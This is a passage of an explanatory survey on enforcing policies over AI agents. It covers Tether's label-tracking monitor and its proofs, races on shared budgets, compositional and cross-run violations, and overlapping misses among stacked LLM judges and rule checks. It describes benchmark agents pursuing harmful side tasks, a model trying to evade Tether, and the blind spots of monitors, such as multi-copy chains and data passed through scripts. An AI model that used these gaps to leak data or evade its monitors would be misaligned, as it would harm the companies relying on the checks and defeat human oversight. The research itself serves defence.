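Tether judges each command by its effects in a disposable copy of the file system, because a command that starts a script shows little of what the script will do. It records the command's system calls, and a local proxy holds network requests until Tether reaches a verdict. Tether translates these records into 11 abstract actions, such as read, write, copy and upload. The translation is deliberately cautious, so if a program reads three files and then sends something to a website, Tether treats all three as uploaded, even if the message contained nothing from them.

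Labels then travel with the data. Tether keeps a label σ(f) for each file f and a label T for the agent's working memory, meaning whatever the model has taken in. In the policy that Sistla and colleagues tested, the confidentiality labels are Public, Internal, Sensitive and Secret, from least to most strict, and another scale separates trusted from untrusted data. If a ⊔ b is the stricter of two labels, the main updates are:

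- When the agent reads f, T becomes T ⊔ σ(f).
- When the agent writes to f from memory, σ(f) becomes σ(f) ⊔ T.
- When a command copies f to g, σ(g) becomes σ(f), or the label of g's folder if that is stricter.

Copying doesn't change T, because the file's contents never reach the model. Uploading doesn't change any labels, but the policy checks them before the data leaves.

In the earlier example, an agent uploads a status report, copies a sensitive inventory over it and uploads the file again. The rule permits an upload only if the file's label is Public.

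| Command | Report's label before | Verdict | Report's label after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload the report | Public | Allow | Public |
| Copy the inventory over the report | Public | Allow | Sensitive |
| Upload the report again | Sensitive | Deny | Sensitive |

If the agent copies the inventory to a temporary file and then copies that file over the report, the Sensitive label carries over to each copy and Tether still denies the upload. A status file that the agent copies from a public template stays Public, so the agent can upload it.

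A policy without labels has to describe each route that data might take. Sistla and colleagues compare Tether with Dogwood, an AWS engine that extends Cedar with conditions on past events. A Dogwood rule can deny the upload of a file that the agent copied from the inventory, but chains of two and three copies each need another rule. If there are m ways to copy a file, covering chains of up to k copies takes m + m² + … + mᵏ patterns. Three ways and up to four copies require 120 patterns, and a chain of five copies evades them all. A broad rule against uploading anything written after the agent read the inventory would catch every chain but also block the harmless status file.

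#### How Tether combines policies

Tether uses deny-overrides, and one policy can require others. The tested policy requires four smaller ones, with 24 rules in total, which cover secrets and file integrity, system files, network traffic, and administrator rights. An action goes ahead only if all four allow it. The four are like separate evaluators, but they share one set of labels and run in one engine. A policy can also include another as a "grant", which can permit an action only when none of the policy's own rules applies.

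Sistla and colleagues proved four properties in Lean for every policy in this language:

1. If a rule denies an action, adding more rules to the policy cannot reverse the denial.
2. If a required policy denies an action, the whole policy denies it.
3. The order of the rules and of the included policies doesn't affect the verdict.
4. A denied action leaves all labels and the agent's privileges unchanged.

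Because of the last property, Tether never has to reverse an update after its own denial. A separate evaluator that tracks daily totals sometimes has to, when another evaluator denies a payment. But a policy that has no rules and allows everything by default also has all four properties, so these properties don't show that confidential data stays inside.

#### How a user proves an invariant

For that, the user describes a bad state that must never occur. This check expresses the invariant that the agent never takes in secret data:

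```
security_check noSecretAccess : Label where
  assume: Taint.C ⊑ Sensitive
  bad: ¬(Taint.C ⊑ Sensitive)
```

`Taint.C` is the confidentiality part of the label T, and ⊑ means "no stricter than". The user wants a proof that if the agent's memory starts with nothing above Sensitive, it never contains anything above Sensitive. Formally, for a starting state S₀ and every sequence of actions ā,

¬bad(exec(S₀, ā)),

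where exec gives the state after the monitor has handled the whole sequence.

The argument has the same form as the one for the daily limit. The invariant holds at the start of the run by assumption. After that, only reading a local resource or receiving network data can raise T, and the policy denies both if the source is Secret. Any permitted read therefore combines two labels that are no stricter than Sensitive, so the result is no stricter than Sensitive. If the invariant holds before an action, it also holds afterward, so by induction it holds after any number of actions.

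This result would be of little use if data could move without its label. Sistla and colleagues therefore also proved that nothing labeled Secret at the start flows into the agent's memory, whatever happens to the labels later.

A language model either drafts a proof for the user or looks for a counterexample, which is a sequence of permitted actions that leads to the bad state. Lean checks the result, so a faulty proof doesn't pass.

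Sistla and colleagues proved that their policy upholds seven invariants from any starting state. One, which is close to the company's condition on confidential files, allows Sensitive data to reach only local machines and the application's own services, and Secret data to reach only local machines. Another prevents the agent from gaining administrator rights after it has read sensitive or untrusted data. But Tether doesn't yet track amounts or counts, so it can't express the $250 limit.

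The company could run a separate payment evaluator alongside Tether, but Tether's proofs wouldn't automatically cover the combination. When Tether allows a deletion, it resets the file's label to the lowest level. If another evaluator denies the deletion after Tether has reset the label, perhaps because the company has to keep the file for its auditors, the confidential file still exists but counts as Public, and the agent can upload it. Tether's guarantee that a denied action changes nothing covers only its own denials. To extend the proof to both evaluators, engineers would have to make Tether update labels only after the final decision.

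#### What Tether caught and what was out of scope

Sistla and colleagues compared Tether with Auto Mode, the LLM judge in Anthropic's Claude Code, by replaying recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks. They tested Auto Mode first with its default rules and then with Tether's policy. In some runs, the agent pursued a harmful side task as well as its ordinary one.

| Monitor | MonitoringBenchHonest: attacks caught | False alarms | LinuxArena: attacks caught | False alarms |
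|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | 199 of 199 | 2.3% | 145 of 145 | 5.0% |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 173 of 199 | 35.3% | 142 of 145 | 5.7% |
| Auto Mode with Tether's policy | 164 of 199 | 14.7% | 143 of 145 | 1.7% |

Tether caught every attack in the test (100% recall). Of its 74 false alarms, 50 came from edits to protected files that the task hadn't called for, and 7 from contact with undeclared hosts. The other 17 came from reads of sensitive or secret files, for example when the agent searched the whole disk for a word.

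The comparison favors Tether because it includes only runs in which Tether could trace and model every action. Sistla and colleagues also refined their policy on recordings from the benchmarks, so a new user might get more false alarms.

The Tether study left out runs with background processes or database queries. Tether can block both outright, but it can't yet distinguish harmful uses from harmless ones. The study also left out attacks that break no rule about data flow, such as adding malicious code to a file that the agent may edit. By the study's count, 28.2% of MonitoringBenchHonest runs and 22.1% of LinuxArena runs need a check that can judge content. Like any monitor that judges one run at a time, Tether can't enforce requirements that compare several runs.

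### What a proof takes for granted

Tether's proofs are about abstract actions, and no proof covers the software that infers those actions from system calls. If that software misses a copy, the copy doesn't get the file's label, and a later upload can leak the file's contents.

Tether's policy has a proof, but confidence in the monitor's facts rests on testing. Sistla and colleagues generated file operations with known effects, carried them out through randomly chosen mechanisms such as pipes and links, and compared Tether's verdicts with the correct ones. They also had a language model try to get around the monitor on ten tasks. The model's success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions of Tether, as the tests exposed flaws such as a failure to track hard links, which give one file a second name.

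The theorems about Tether also assume that the starting labels are correct. In the tested policy, a file that matches no labeling rule counts as Public, so the agent could upload an unlabeled price list and every theorem would still hold.

A proof also can't establish that the written rule is the one people intended. In a trial on a telecom company's policy, NOMOS turned the clause "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request" into a rule that forbids payment requests while a bill is overdue, which is when the company wants to send them. The rule passed all the structural checks. Yu and colleagues detected the mistake by replaying recorded runs in which the agent had completed its task. The rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in those runs. This kind of replay can find rules that block legitimate work, but not rules that are too lax or missing.

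Miculicich and colleagues likewise rely on the user to confirm that the generated conditions match the original request. Confirming this can be difficult even for a condition as simple as "at most $250 a day". If the total resets at midnight, the agent can spend $250 at 11:55 p.m. and another $250 ten minutes later. A proof that spending since midnight never exceeds $250 would still be correct, but only the company can decide whether that is the limit it wanted.

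## How can every check pass and the policy still be broken?

The purchasing agent buys toner, paper and a desk lamp on the same day for $90 each. Each purchase is below the $100 limit, but the $270 total exceeds the daily limit of $250. Kurady and colleagues use this example to illustrate what they call a compositional policy violation, in which every step complies with the rule applied to it but the run as a whole breaks the policy. A running total prevents this particular violation, at least when payments arrive one at a time.

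### Two payments at the same moment

Suppose the company has spent $90 today, and two copies of the agent each propose another $90 payment at almost the same time.

| Step | Payment A | Payment B | Stored total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads $90 | | $90 |
| 2 | | Reads $90 | $90 |
| 3 | Computes $180, passes | | $90 |
| 4 | | Computes $180, passes | $90 |
| 5 | Goes out, stores $180 | | $180 |
| 6 | | Goes out, stores $180 | $180 |

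Each check applied the rule correctly to the number it read, but the company has spent $270. The stored total is also wrong, so the evaluator would allow another $70 payment, which would bring the real total to $340. The proof about the daily limit required every purchase to add its full price to the total, and the second purchase added nothing.

*Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) calls this failure "stale authorization" because the system acts on an allow verdict after the facts behind it have changed. The failure is easy to overlook if the two payments come from different bank accounts. A database that stops two programs from changing the same account at once would not detect a conflict, because the payments affect each other only through the shared total.

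The repair is to check the limit and reserve the money in one atomic operation, meaning one that no other request can interrupt. In a database, the evaluator could run this command before it allows a $90 payment:

```
UPDATE daily_budget
SET    reserved = reserved + 90
WHERE  day = CURRENT_DATE
  AND  reserved + 90 <= 250;
```

The database applies one such change to the row at a time. Payment A raises the reserved amount from $90 to $180. Payment B would raise it to $270, so the command changes nothing and the evaluator denies the payment.

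*Agent libOS* (2026), a runtime system for agents, separates such a reservation from a preliminary check, which rejects requests that clearly don't fit the budget but reserves no money for the others. It releases a reservation if the action definitely never started. If the outcome is unclear and there is no better measurement, it charges the maximum, so a $90 payment that timed out would count as spent.

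Peng and Wu measured the problem with 256 transfers that competed for a budget with room for 50. In one version, the calling program looked up the amount already spent and passed it to Cedar with each request. An average of 80.8 transfers went through, although Cedar evaluated its rule correctly each time. Three repairs each let through exactly 50: a lock on the whole system, handwritten database transactions, and their own prototype, MasuGate. MasuGate keeps the policy in separate rules but protects the stored facts that each rule reads until the action has taken effect.

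Locking the whole system is the simplest fix, but it makes unrelated payments wait for each other. MasuGate makes a payment wait only for others that share its budget. In a test with 16 budgets and operations that each took 10 milliseconds, it handled 86.4 transfers a second, compared with 52.7 under the system-wide lock.

Human approval leaves much more time for the facts to change. If the company has spent $90 and the agent asks for approval of a $120 order, the order fits within the daily limit. But if another $90 payment goes through while the manager is deciding, the order would bring the total to $300, which is over the limit. The system can check the limit again after the approval, but it may then have to refuse an order the manager has just approved. Or it can reserve the $120 while the manager decides, which keeps the approval valid but may block other purchases for an order that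 the manager then rejects. In Peng and Wu's test of a single pending approval, a second check let a competing transfer take the money first. A reservation preserved the approval and still let all 16 unrelated transfers proceed.

Protecting one total doesn't protect the others. Peng and Wu also ran a scripted purchasing workflow, without a language model, under Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit. The toolkit's cost guard checked and charged each agent's daily cost in one step, and no agent exceeded that limit. The policy engine received the team budget and the inventory as ordinary facts, and an average of 12.6 of the 71.6 completed workflows relied on facts that were no longer true.

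Agents also overspend outside tests. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) catalogs 63 confirmed incidents in which agents overran their budgets for language-model calls. The incidents come from 21 software projects, mostly through public bug reports, so they show that the problem recurs but not how common it is. In eleven of them, one agent handed the same budget to several others at once. When Khan reproduced this pattern, spending exceeded the limit in all 30 trials with an unlocked shared budget and in none with a properly locked counter. Khan's remedy is a budget type in the Rust programming language that causes a compile error if a program tries to use the same money twice. It keeps to the limit no better than the locked counter, but it doesn't rely on a programmer remembering to use the lock.

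### Four ways to break a policy without a faulty step

Kurady and colleagues distinguish the violations they study from timing errors like the one above. In their cases, the steps run one after another, and each does exactly what its designers intended. The researchers describe four types of violation.

| Type | How the policy breaks | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative sum violation | Permitted amounts add up to more than a limit that no step checks | Add a check on the total |
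| Threshold laundering | An amount passes a check, and a later step pushes it over the limit | Repeat the check on the final amount |
| Authority creep | Several steps each remove a reason for sending the case to a higher authority | Have the routing step recount from the original evidence |
| Context collapse | A chain of summaries drops facts that the decision needs | Make the decision again from the original documents |

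The three $90 purchases violate the policy through their cumulative sum. Checking the total prevents this only if the total includes every purchase the policy covers. If two purchasing agents keep separate running totals, each can spend $250, so the company can spend $500 in all.

The example of threshold laundering comes from commercial insurance. Before quoting a price, an insurer requires a manager to review any account with more than $250,000 of losses in the past five years. The first document lists losses of $210,000, so the check passes and the account goes to automatic quoting. A second document then adds a $75,000 claim from the same period, which brings the losses to $285,000. Nothing repeats the check, so the insurer quotes a price without a manager's review. The same fault occurs when a delivery charge takes an order over $100 after the order has passed the amount check.

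An alternative is to run the check last. Kurady and colleagues accept that this works for one quantity but object that a workflow may check several, such as losses, premiums and exposure, which become final at different steps. That is a good reason not to attach the check to any one of those steps. But a check immediately before the insurer commits itself comes after all of them, and their own repair amounts to the same thing.

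In the example of authority creep, the insurer must escalate any account with three or more material exceptions to its guidelines. Software flags four possible exceptions in an application, and three later steps each remove one.

| Step | Exception removed | Exceptions left |
|---|---|---|
| Flag possible exceptions | None | 4 |
| Standardize property data | An address mismatch, because two locations are the same property | 3 |
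| Reconcile past losses | A loss that matches a claim already on file | 2 |
| Judge how much each discrepancy matters | A difference in floor area within a 5% tolerance | 1 |

The only exception left is an expired certificate, so the router reads a count of one and doesn't escalate. None of the three steps had authority over escalation, and none could have prevented escalation alone, because removing one exception from four leaves three, which still meets the threshold. The second removal brings the count below the threshold, so whichever step runs second appears to be responsible.

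The router can fix this by recounting the exceptions from the original evidence, using the policy's own definition. But someone first has to decide which removals were judgment calls. Kurady and colleagues say that correcting an error, such as deleting a duplicate record, isn't authority creep, whereas choosing between two reasonable interpretations is. In their example, the address and the duplicate loss could both be plain corrections, in which case only two exceptions were ever real and the policy never required escalation. If a language model makes this decision, it may repeat the judgment of the model whose work it is checking, as Kurady and colleagues acknowledge. And if an earlier step deleted the evidence instead of marking it as resolved, no recount is possible.

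Context collapse can leave the person who makes the final decision without the facts they need. In one example, an application contains five facts that together call for a closer review, including a $180,000 loss marked "under investigation". One summary keeps the amount but drops the qualifier, and another drops the loss. The underwriter receives only one of the five facts and approves the account. Checking each summary against the previous one would not reveal the problem, because each is accurate about the text it condenses. Kurady and colleagues acknowledge that deciding again from the original documents can cost nearly as much as doing the work without automation.

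All of these examples are constructed. The paper proposes a detector that keeps the full record of each run and recalculates the relevant quantities, but it reports no measurements. Three of the four authors list addresses at the company runctrl.ai, so they may have a commercial interest in such a detector. That doesn't affect the arithmetic in the examples, but the examples don't show how often these violations occur.

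### When the agent itself is split into parts

Li and Wang (2026), in *Governance at the Boundary*, measured a loss of information similar to context collapse. They gave agents 100 variants of bank tasks that involved verifying customers and looking for signs of money laundering. In one arrangement, a single agent did everything. In another, three stages ran in sequence, each receiving only a summary from the one before. In the third, a coordinator assigned work to specialized subagents and read their written reports.

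Li and Wang counted how often the agents found a fact relevant to the bank's policy but lost it before it reached the part that had to act on it. The table covers tasks in which the fact had to pass through two handoffs in the divided arrangements.

| Model | Single agent | Three stages | Coordinator and subagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0 of 16 (0%) | 9 of 16 (56%) | 22 of 26 (85%) |
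| gpt-4.1-mini | 0 of 27 (0%) | 1 of 30 (3%) | 1 of 18 (6%) |

The single agent's result is zero by definition because it has no handoffs. The difference between the two models suggests that the loss depends heavily on how well a model writes summaries, although the counts are small. Losing a warning sign caused the agent to miss a needed escalation, and losing a fact that cleared the customer caused it to escalate unnecessarily.

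Only 8 of 596 runs completed the task, had no critical violation and escalated correctly, so the study can't show how much the handoffs would matter for an agent that usually gets such cases right. The study is also about splitting the agent rather than the checks. An evaluator that reads only the final handoff depends on a subagent's summary, while a data evaluator that reads the tools' own results doesn't.

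### Permissions that shrink as data moves

A run can also break a policy by moving data through a series of permitted tools. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads a salary spreadsheet, fetches industry figures from the web, summarizes both and emails the summary to a distribution list. The agent has permission to use all four tools, but the salary data was for internal use only, and some of it has left in the email.

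ChainCaps gives each piece of data a list of the destinations it may still reach. If a tool t combines inputs x₁ to xₖ into an output y, the list for y is

B(y) = Pass(t) ∩ B(x₁) ∩ … ∩ B(xₖ),

where B(x) is the list for x and Pass(t) is the widest list that any output of t may have. The symbol ∩ keeps only what appears on every list. Here the agent may show the salary data on screen but not send it out, while the industry figures may go anywhere. The summary may therefore appear on screen, but ChainCaps blocks the email. No series of tools can restore a destination that one of the inputs lacked, because each step can only keep the list or shorten it. OBPE's restrictions narrow in the same way, but ChainCaps attaches them to the data, so they follow it from one tool to the next.

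ChainCaps cannot tell which parts of a model's input influenced its output, so, like FORGE, it cautiously assumes that all of them did. A company can permit an exception by issuing a signed, single-use token for a particular transfer.

Jiang and colleagues tested five models on 82 tasks (56 attacks and 26 ordinary tasks), with three runs of each. Without ChainCaps, between 25.2% and 67.8% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model. With it, 0% to 4.8% succeeded, and agents still completed 96–100% of the ordinary tasks. That completion rate is probably too favorable, because the false-alarm rate was 45% in a separate set of harder ordinary scenarios. It fell to 20% when the system cleared its record of the model's input between tasks. The system's designers also created the tasks and focused them on this type of failure, so the attack rates don't describe normal use.

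The results depend most on the tool descriptions, which list each tool's data sources and possible destinations. Jiang and colleagues compared descriptions at three levels of quality.

| Tool descriptions | Attacks blocked | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Written by experts | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Written with a checklist | 90.9% | 100.0% |
| Naive | 27.3% | 50.0% |

Poor descriptions both let attacks through and stopped legitimate work. ChainCaps could stop the purchasing company's agent from copying a confidential price into a payment note, but only if somebody had recorded that the payment tool sends text to an outsider. The company has this gap because nobody had thought of that. Accurate descriptions don't help when data moves where the system can't see it. The attacks that still succeeded included ones in which the agent wrote a script and ran it later, or passed data between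 programs on the command line.

### A violation that no single run contains

A running total, a second check on the final amount and a shrinking list of destinations all work within one run or one stored total. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a violation that none of them can detect.

The paper's example is an assistant that arranges meetings. The user lets it share when they are free or busy, but not why. In one run, a busy period on the calendar is an ordinary meeting, and the assistant offers slot 10. In another, the same period is a confidential job interview, and the assistant offers slot 11, though everything else is the same, including which slots are free. Both offers are permissible, since the user is free at both times. But the assistant's choice depends on the reason for the busy period, so someone who knows its habits could learn something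 about that reason from the slot it offers.

Pandey and colleagues check such runs against a policy with five parts:

- **Intent:** the agent's actions stay within the user's task.
- **Purpose:** what the agent discloses depends only on information that its purpose authorizes it to use.
- **Provenance:** outputs don't come from untrusted or restricted sources in ways the policy forbids.
- **Consent:** disclosures stay within what the user agreed to, both individually and in total.
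- **Delegation:** the agent uses authority that somebody delegated to it only after confirming that the authority is still valid.

The assistant breaks the purpose rule, which is a hyperproperty, meaning a condition on a set of runs taken together. "No payment above $100 without approval" is an ordinary property, because one run is enough to show a violation. "The reason for a busy period must not affect the slots offered" requires at least two runs. Formally, for any two runs t and t′,

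if low(t) = low(t′) and D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)), then α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′)).

Here low(t) is the request and the declared purpose, and hi(t) is the sensitive information the agent may read, here the calendar. D keeps only what the purpose authorizes, namely whether each slot is free. The agent discloses obs(t), and α keeps the parts that matter to the policy, such as the slots offered. So if two runs have the same request, declared purpose and free slots, the agent must make the same offer in both.

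#### The impossibility proof

The proof concerns monitors that judge one run at a time and never raise a false alarm. It has four steps:

1. Take any single run and compare it with itself. The offers are identical, so a run on its own always satisfies the purpose rule.
2. If a monitor flags that run, it has flagged something that complies with the rule, which is a false alarm.
3. A monitor that never raises a false alarm must therefore accept every run.
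4. It accepts both runs in the calendar example, and both runs in every other violating pair, so it detects no violations of this kind.

The argument applies however the monitor reaches its verdicts, so a more capable LLM judge wouldn't help. But it assumes a strict definition of a false alarm. A monitor could stop the leak by blocking every offer made after the assistant had read the reason for a busy period, but it would also block offers from assistants that ignored the reason, and the strict definition counts those blocks as false alarms.

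Pandey and colleagues credit the theory to two older papers. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) showed that a monitor watching one run and able to halt it can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that a single run can visibly break at some point. Clarkson and Schneider's *Hyperproperties* (2010) extended the theory to rules about sets of runs. Pandey and colleagues' new contribution is to apply these results to the authorization of AI agents and to state exactly when the purpose rule requires a comparison.

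#### What a monitor has to observe

A monitor can check more of the other parts of the policy as it gains access to more information. Pandey and colleagues divide the five parts into eight classes of violation and arrange monitors in levels, each of which adds to the ones before.

| Level | What the monitor can also observe | Classes missed, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| P0 | Nothing beyond the current action | 8 |
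| P1 | An estimate of what the user wants | 7 |
| P2 | Labels on data and on the declared purpose | 6 |
| P3 | Which sources an output came from | 5 |
| P4 | The user's consent to each action | 4 |
| P5 | Delegated authority and whether it is still valid | 3 |
| P5+ | Cumulative records of intent and consent | 2 |
| P6 | Data that moves between domains | 1 |
| P7 | Other runs, for comparison | 0 |

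The numbers in the middle of the ladder depend on how Pandey and colleagues chose to divide the classes, but the last step doesn't, because the proof covers every monitor that judges one run at a time. Pandey and colleagues placed six existing guardrails on the ladder based on their published designs, without running the software. None reached P7, and the two highest, Fides and SAFEFLOW, reached P6.

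#### Tests with judges and a live agent

Nine language models then judged the calendar runs one action at a time, in ten versions with three repetitions each. Eight never blocked an action. The ninth, Kimi-K2.6, blocked something in 3 of 30 trials, and in 1 of 30 trials of a harmless control. All nine blocked an obvious violation, in which the agent forwarded data to an outsider, in every trial, so they weren't simply approving everything.

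When the same models received both runs side by side, eight flagged the pair in all 30 trials, and Llama-4-Maverick flagged it in 17. The proof predicts the models' failure on single runs, since a judge with one run has nothing to compare it with. Their success with pairs is harder to interpret because Pandey and colleagues don't report how often the models flagged a harmless pair.

The test with a live agent involved a different class of violation that a single-run monitor can catch. An agent based on Qwen3-30B handled a calendar task in which each disclosure was acceptable on its own, but together they could exceed what the user had agreed to share. Each condition had 60 runs.

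| Guard | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| Checks each action against the user's intent | 20 |
| Tracks total disclosure | 0 |

The difference between 22 and 20 could easily be due to chance. The guard that tracked the total stopped every violation and blocked none of the 120 harmless control runs. It works like the running total for the $250 limit, so this result supports stateful checks but is not evidence for or against the comparison of runs. A second agent, based on Gemma-4, never broke the rule even without a guard.

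It is less clear whether current models leak information through their choices, as in the calendar example. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no such leak in 80 scheduling runs, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 3.7%. An early analysis mistakenly reported a leak because the software was counting a word whose phrasing happened to differ between the two conditions, although the slots offered were the same. A monitor that compares runs could make the same mistake if its designers chose α badly.

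### Does this favor a single engine?

A daily limit holds when every payment goes through the same total and the check and the reservation happen together. One daily-total evaluator that reserves money atomically would enforce the limit as well as a single engine that tracks past actions, such as FORGE or Sapien, so the cumulative failures don't rule out small evaluators. Using a single engine doesn't guarantee that the limit holds, since Cedar was the only policy engine in one version of Peng and Wu's test and let through about 80 transfers when the limit allowed only 50. FORGE does have an advantage when several agents share a task because, as Palumbo and colleagues point out, its rules can follow dependencies from one agent to another.

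If the daily-total evaluator reserves money for a payment and another evaluator then denies the payment, the composition also has to release the money. Until it does, another agent's legitimate purchase may fail for lack of funds. Running the daily-total evaluator last avoids this. A single engine can likewise reserve the money after every other rule has passed.

A single engine has a clearer advantage against threshold laundering and authority creep. In both, one component has the rule and another has the evidence. An engine that has both when the action takes effect can apply the rule to the right facts. Separate evaluators need a shared record of the original evidence, and they have to judge the final version of the action. Kurady and colleagues argue that "a single monolithic check" can't carry out all four repairs, because each needs different infrastructure. Their argument supports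 keeping the record separate from the component that evaluates it, but it doesn't show that evaluation needs several components, because one engine could read the same record.

Both designs face another limit if the agent can write and run its own programs. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, prove that no check can block every program that behaves like a given dangerous one without also blocking some harmless programs. The same program can be written in infinitely many ways, and no general method can decide whether two programs behave alike. They add that agents that are each provably safe alone can still be unsafe as a group. The result about programs doesn't affect a check that compares a payment with a limit, which is simple arithmetic, but it is a good reason not to give the purchasing agent a tool that runs arbitrary code.

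Neither design handles the calendar violation well. Evaluators that each examine one run will all allow it, so a rule that combines their decisions has no denial to act on. FORGE could be configured to treat every offer as dependent on the reason for the busy period, since the model has read that reason, but it would then block honest offers too. The remaining option is to compare runs, either in a later audit or by running the assistant a second time with an ordinary meeting in place of the interview. If the assistant picks randomly among free slots, one difference between two runs proves little, so a reliable comparison needs many runs and gives only a statistical answer.

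A company can also prevent the violation without detecting it. If the software removes the titles from calendar entries before the model reads them, the assistant's choice can't depend on the titles. Either design can do this, and OBPE already removes fields from responses. But the assistant then can't use the titles for legitimate purposes either, such as knowing to leave the user half an hour to recover after the interview.

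## Do separate evaluators make separate mistakes?

Each of the purchasing company's four conditions depends on a single evaluator, so if the data evaluator misses a confidential passage in an email, the passage gets out. The company could add a second check for confidential content, such as an LLM judge that reads every outgoing email. Under deny-overrides, a confidential passage would then get out only if both checks missed it.

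The usual argument for stacking checks this way is that their miss rates multiply. If each check misses 10% of leaks and the misses are independent, two checks together miss 1% (0.1 × 0.1) and three miss 0.1%. Kaptein and colleagues' formula for combining scores also assumes independence. But if the checks all miss exactly the same leaks, 10% still get out.

### Why independent work doesn't produce independent errors

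Software engineers faced this question when they built several versions of one safety-critical program, hoping that one would work where another failed. Eckhardt and Lee showed that even versions developed independently by separate teams fail together more often than they would if their failures were statistically independent, because some inputs are harder than others for every team. Littlewood and Miller (1989) built on this result in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*.

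Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, explain the mathematics. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on input x. On any one input, two versions fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

The first term is the multiplication result. The second is the variance of the difficulty, which is zero only if every input is equally hard.

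Suppose 80% of leaks are easy to spot and each check misses 5% of those, while the other 20% are hard and each check misses 30% of them. Each check then misses 10% of all leaks. The share that both miss is 0.8 × 0.25% + 0.2 × 9% = 2%, twice the 1% given by multiplying their overall miss rates.

Littlewood and Miller extended the model to versions built by different methods, where each method has its own hard inputs. The variance in the formula then becomes a covariance, which can be negative. If the 20% of leaks that are hard for each check are easy for the other, only 0.6 × 0.25% + 0.4 × 1.5% = 0.75% of leaks get past both. In theory, then, two checks built by different methods can together miss fewer leaks than two checks that fail independently.

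Using more than one version can improve reliability even when their failures overlap. Littlewood and colleagues describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, in which programmers wrote 27 versions of one program and the researchers ran each on a million test cases. The results clearly ruled out independent failures, but systems that needed two of three versions to be right were, on average, about ten times as reliable as single versions. Some of these systems were less reliable than some single versions, so the average doesn't guarantee that a particular combination will be more reliable.

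### Rules and judges on the same actions

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured the overlap in mistakes among checks on agent actions. The test used 1,119 labeled actions from three collections, including commands that destroy data or expose passwords. A check should block 560 of the actions, allow 379, and only warn about the remaining 180, which Yang left out of the error rates.

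One layer consisted of 174 rules, each a pattern that software matches against the text of the action. The other four were LLM judges: GPT-5.5 and three Claude models, Haiku, Sonnet and Opus (two versions of Opus were used). Every layer could return allow, warn, block or review, where "review" passes the decision to a human. The rules come from AgentTrust, a system that Yang develops, which also supplied all three collections.

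Yang converts the share of actions that every layer missed into a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers",

n = ln(P_joint) / ln(g),

where P_joint is that share and g is the geometric mean of the layers' individual miss rates. The formula answers the question of how many independent layers, each with miss rate g, would produce the observed result. Two layers with independent errors give n = 2. Two equally accurate layers that miss exactly the same actions give n = 1.

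The rules missed 13.4% of the 560 actions and one of the judges missed 10.5%. Both missed 7 actions, or 1.25%. So g = √(0.134 × 0.105) ≈ 0.119, and

n = ln(0.0125) / ln(0.119) ≈ 2.06.

Two of the judges each missed 59 of the 560 actions, which is also 10.5%. Multiplication predicts that both would miss about 6. They both missed 29, or 5.2%, so

n = ln(29/560) / ln(59/560) ≈ 1.32.

In these examples an answer of "review" counts as a catch. The next table gives n under both ways of counting.

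| Layers | Review counts as a catch | Review counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 1.21 to 1.57 | 1.22 to 1.44 |
| Four judges | 1.79 | 1.65 |
| Rules and one judge | 1.80 to 2.13 | 1.86 to 2.09 |
| Rules and four judges | 2.25 | 2.77 |

The last row is unreliable because only two actions were missed by all five layers. The middle rows are more useful. If review counts as a miss, all four judges missed the same 19 actions, while the rules and a single judge both missed between 7 and 14, depending on the judge. One judge and a set of rules therefore did better than four judges and cost less to run.

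Choosing judges from different vendors helped little. Yang tested a DeepSeek judge on two of the collections, and pairing it with the GPT-5.5 judge gave n = 1.26 when "review" counted as a miss.

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, found something similar for agents that carry out tasks. In one setup, two agents worked one after the other on 6,000 retail and financial tasks. When both ran on the same model, both failed 90.0% of the tasks that at least one of them failed. When the second agent ran on another vendor's model, the figure was about 79%. Using two different models consistently reduced the overlap, but choosing them from different vendors had no consistent further effect. The first agent may cause some of the overlap by passing its mistakes to the second, although agents that worked separately showed the same pattern.

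The value of n can be high even when one check is useless. Suppose one check misses 50% of leaks, another misses 5%, and the weaker check misses everything the stronger one misses. Then n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.158) ≈ 1.62, although the weaker check catches no additional leaks. Yang therefore reports n next to the lowest value that the layers' individual miss rates allow. For the rules and one judge, that minimum is at most 1.09 if review counts as a miss, so the measured values are well above it.

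### What another layer adds

A check's accuracy on its own is a poor guide to what it adds to existing checks. Yang added a pack of rules for cloud services to the rule layer, which cut the layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% (counting review as a miss). But when combined with any three of the four judges, the larger rule set caught exactly the same actions as the original. Nearly all of the pack's new catches were in one collection, and all four judges had already caught every one of those actions. This was a single pack, so other additions might do better.

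The original rules caught many more of the actions that three judges missed than a fourth judge did. The three Claude judges together missed 32 actions, of which the GPT-5.5 judge caught 13 and the rules caught 28. For each of the other three possible sets of three judges, the rules caught 17 to 22 of the missed actions and the remaining judge caught at most 6. Even a crude list of 50 forbidden patterns, which missed 85.7% of the actions on its own, caught two or three of the actions that each set missed.

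A company buying a second check on its outgoing email should therefore test the candidates on leaks that its current check misses, because a vendor's overall accuracy figure mostly reflects leaks that the company already catches.

### Does an escalation count as a catch?

The GPT-5.5 judge returned "review" for 47 of the 560 actions. The other judges each returned it for 2 to 17, and the rules returned it for 3. Yang lists five conclusions that depend on how "review" results are counted.

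| Finding | Review counts as a catch | Review counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate of the GPT-5.5 judge alone | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| Correlation between its misses and the other judges' | 0.15 to 0.25 | At least 0.33 |
| Comparisons in which rules and a judge clearly beat two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
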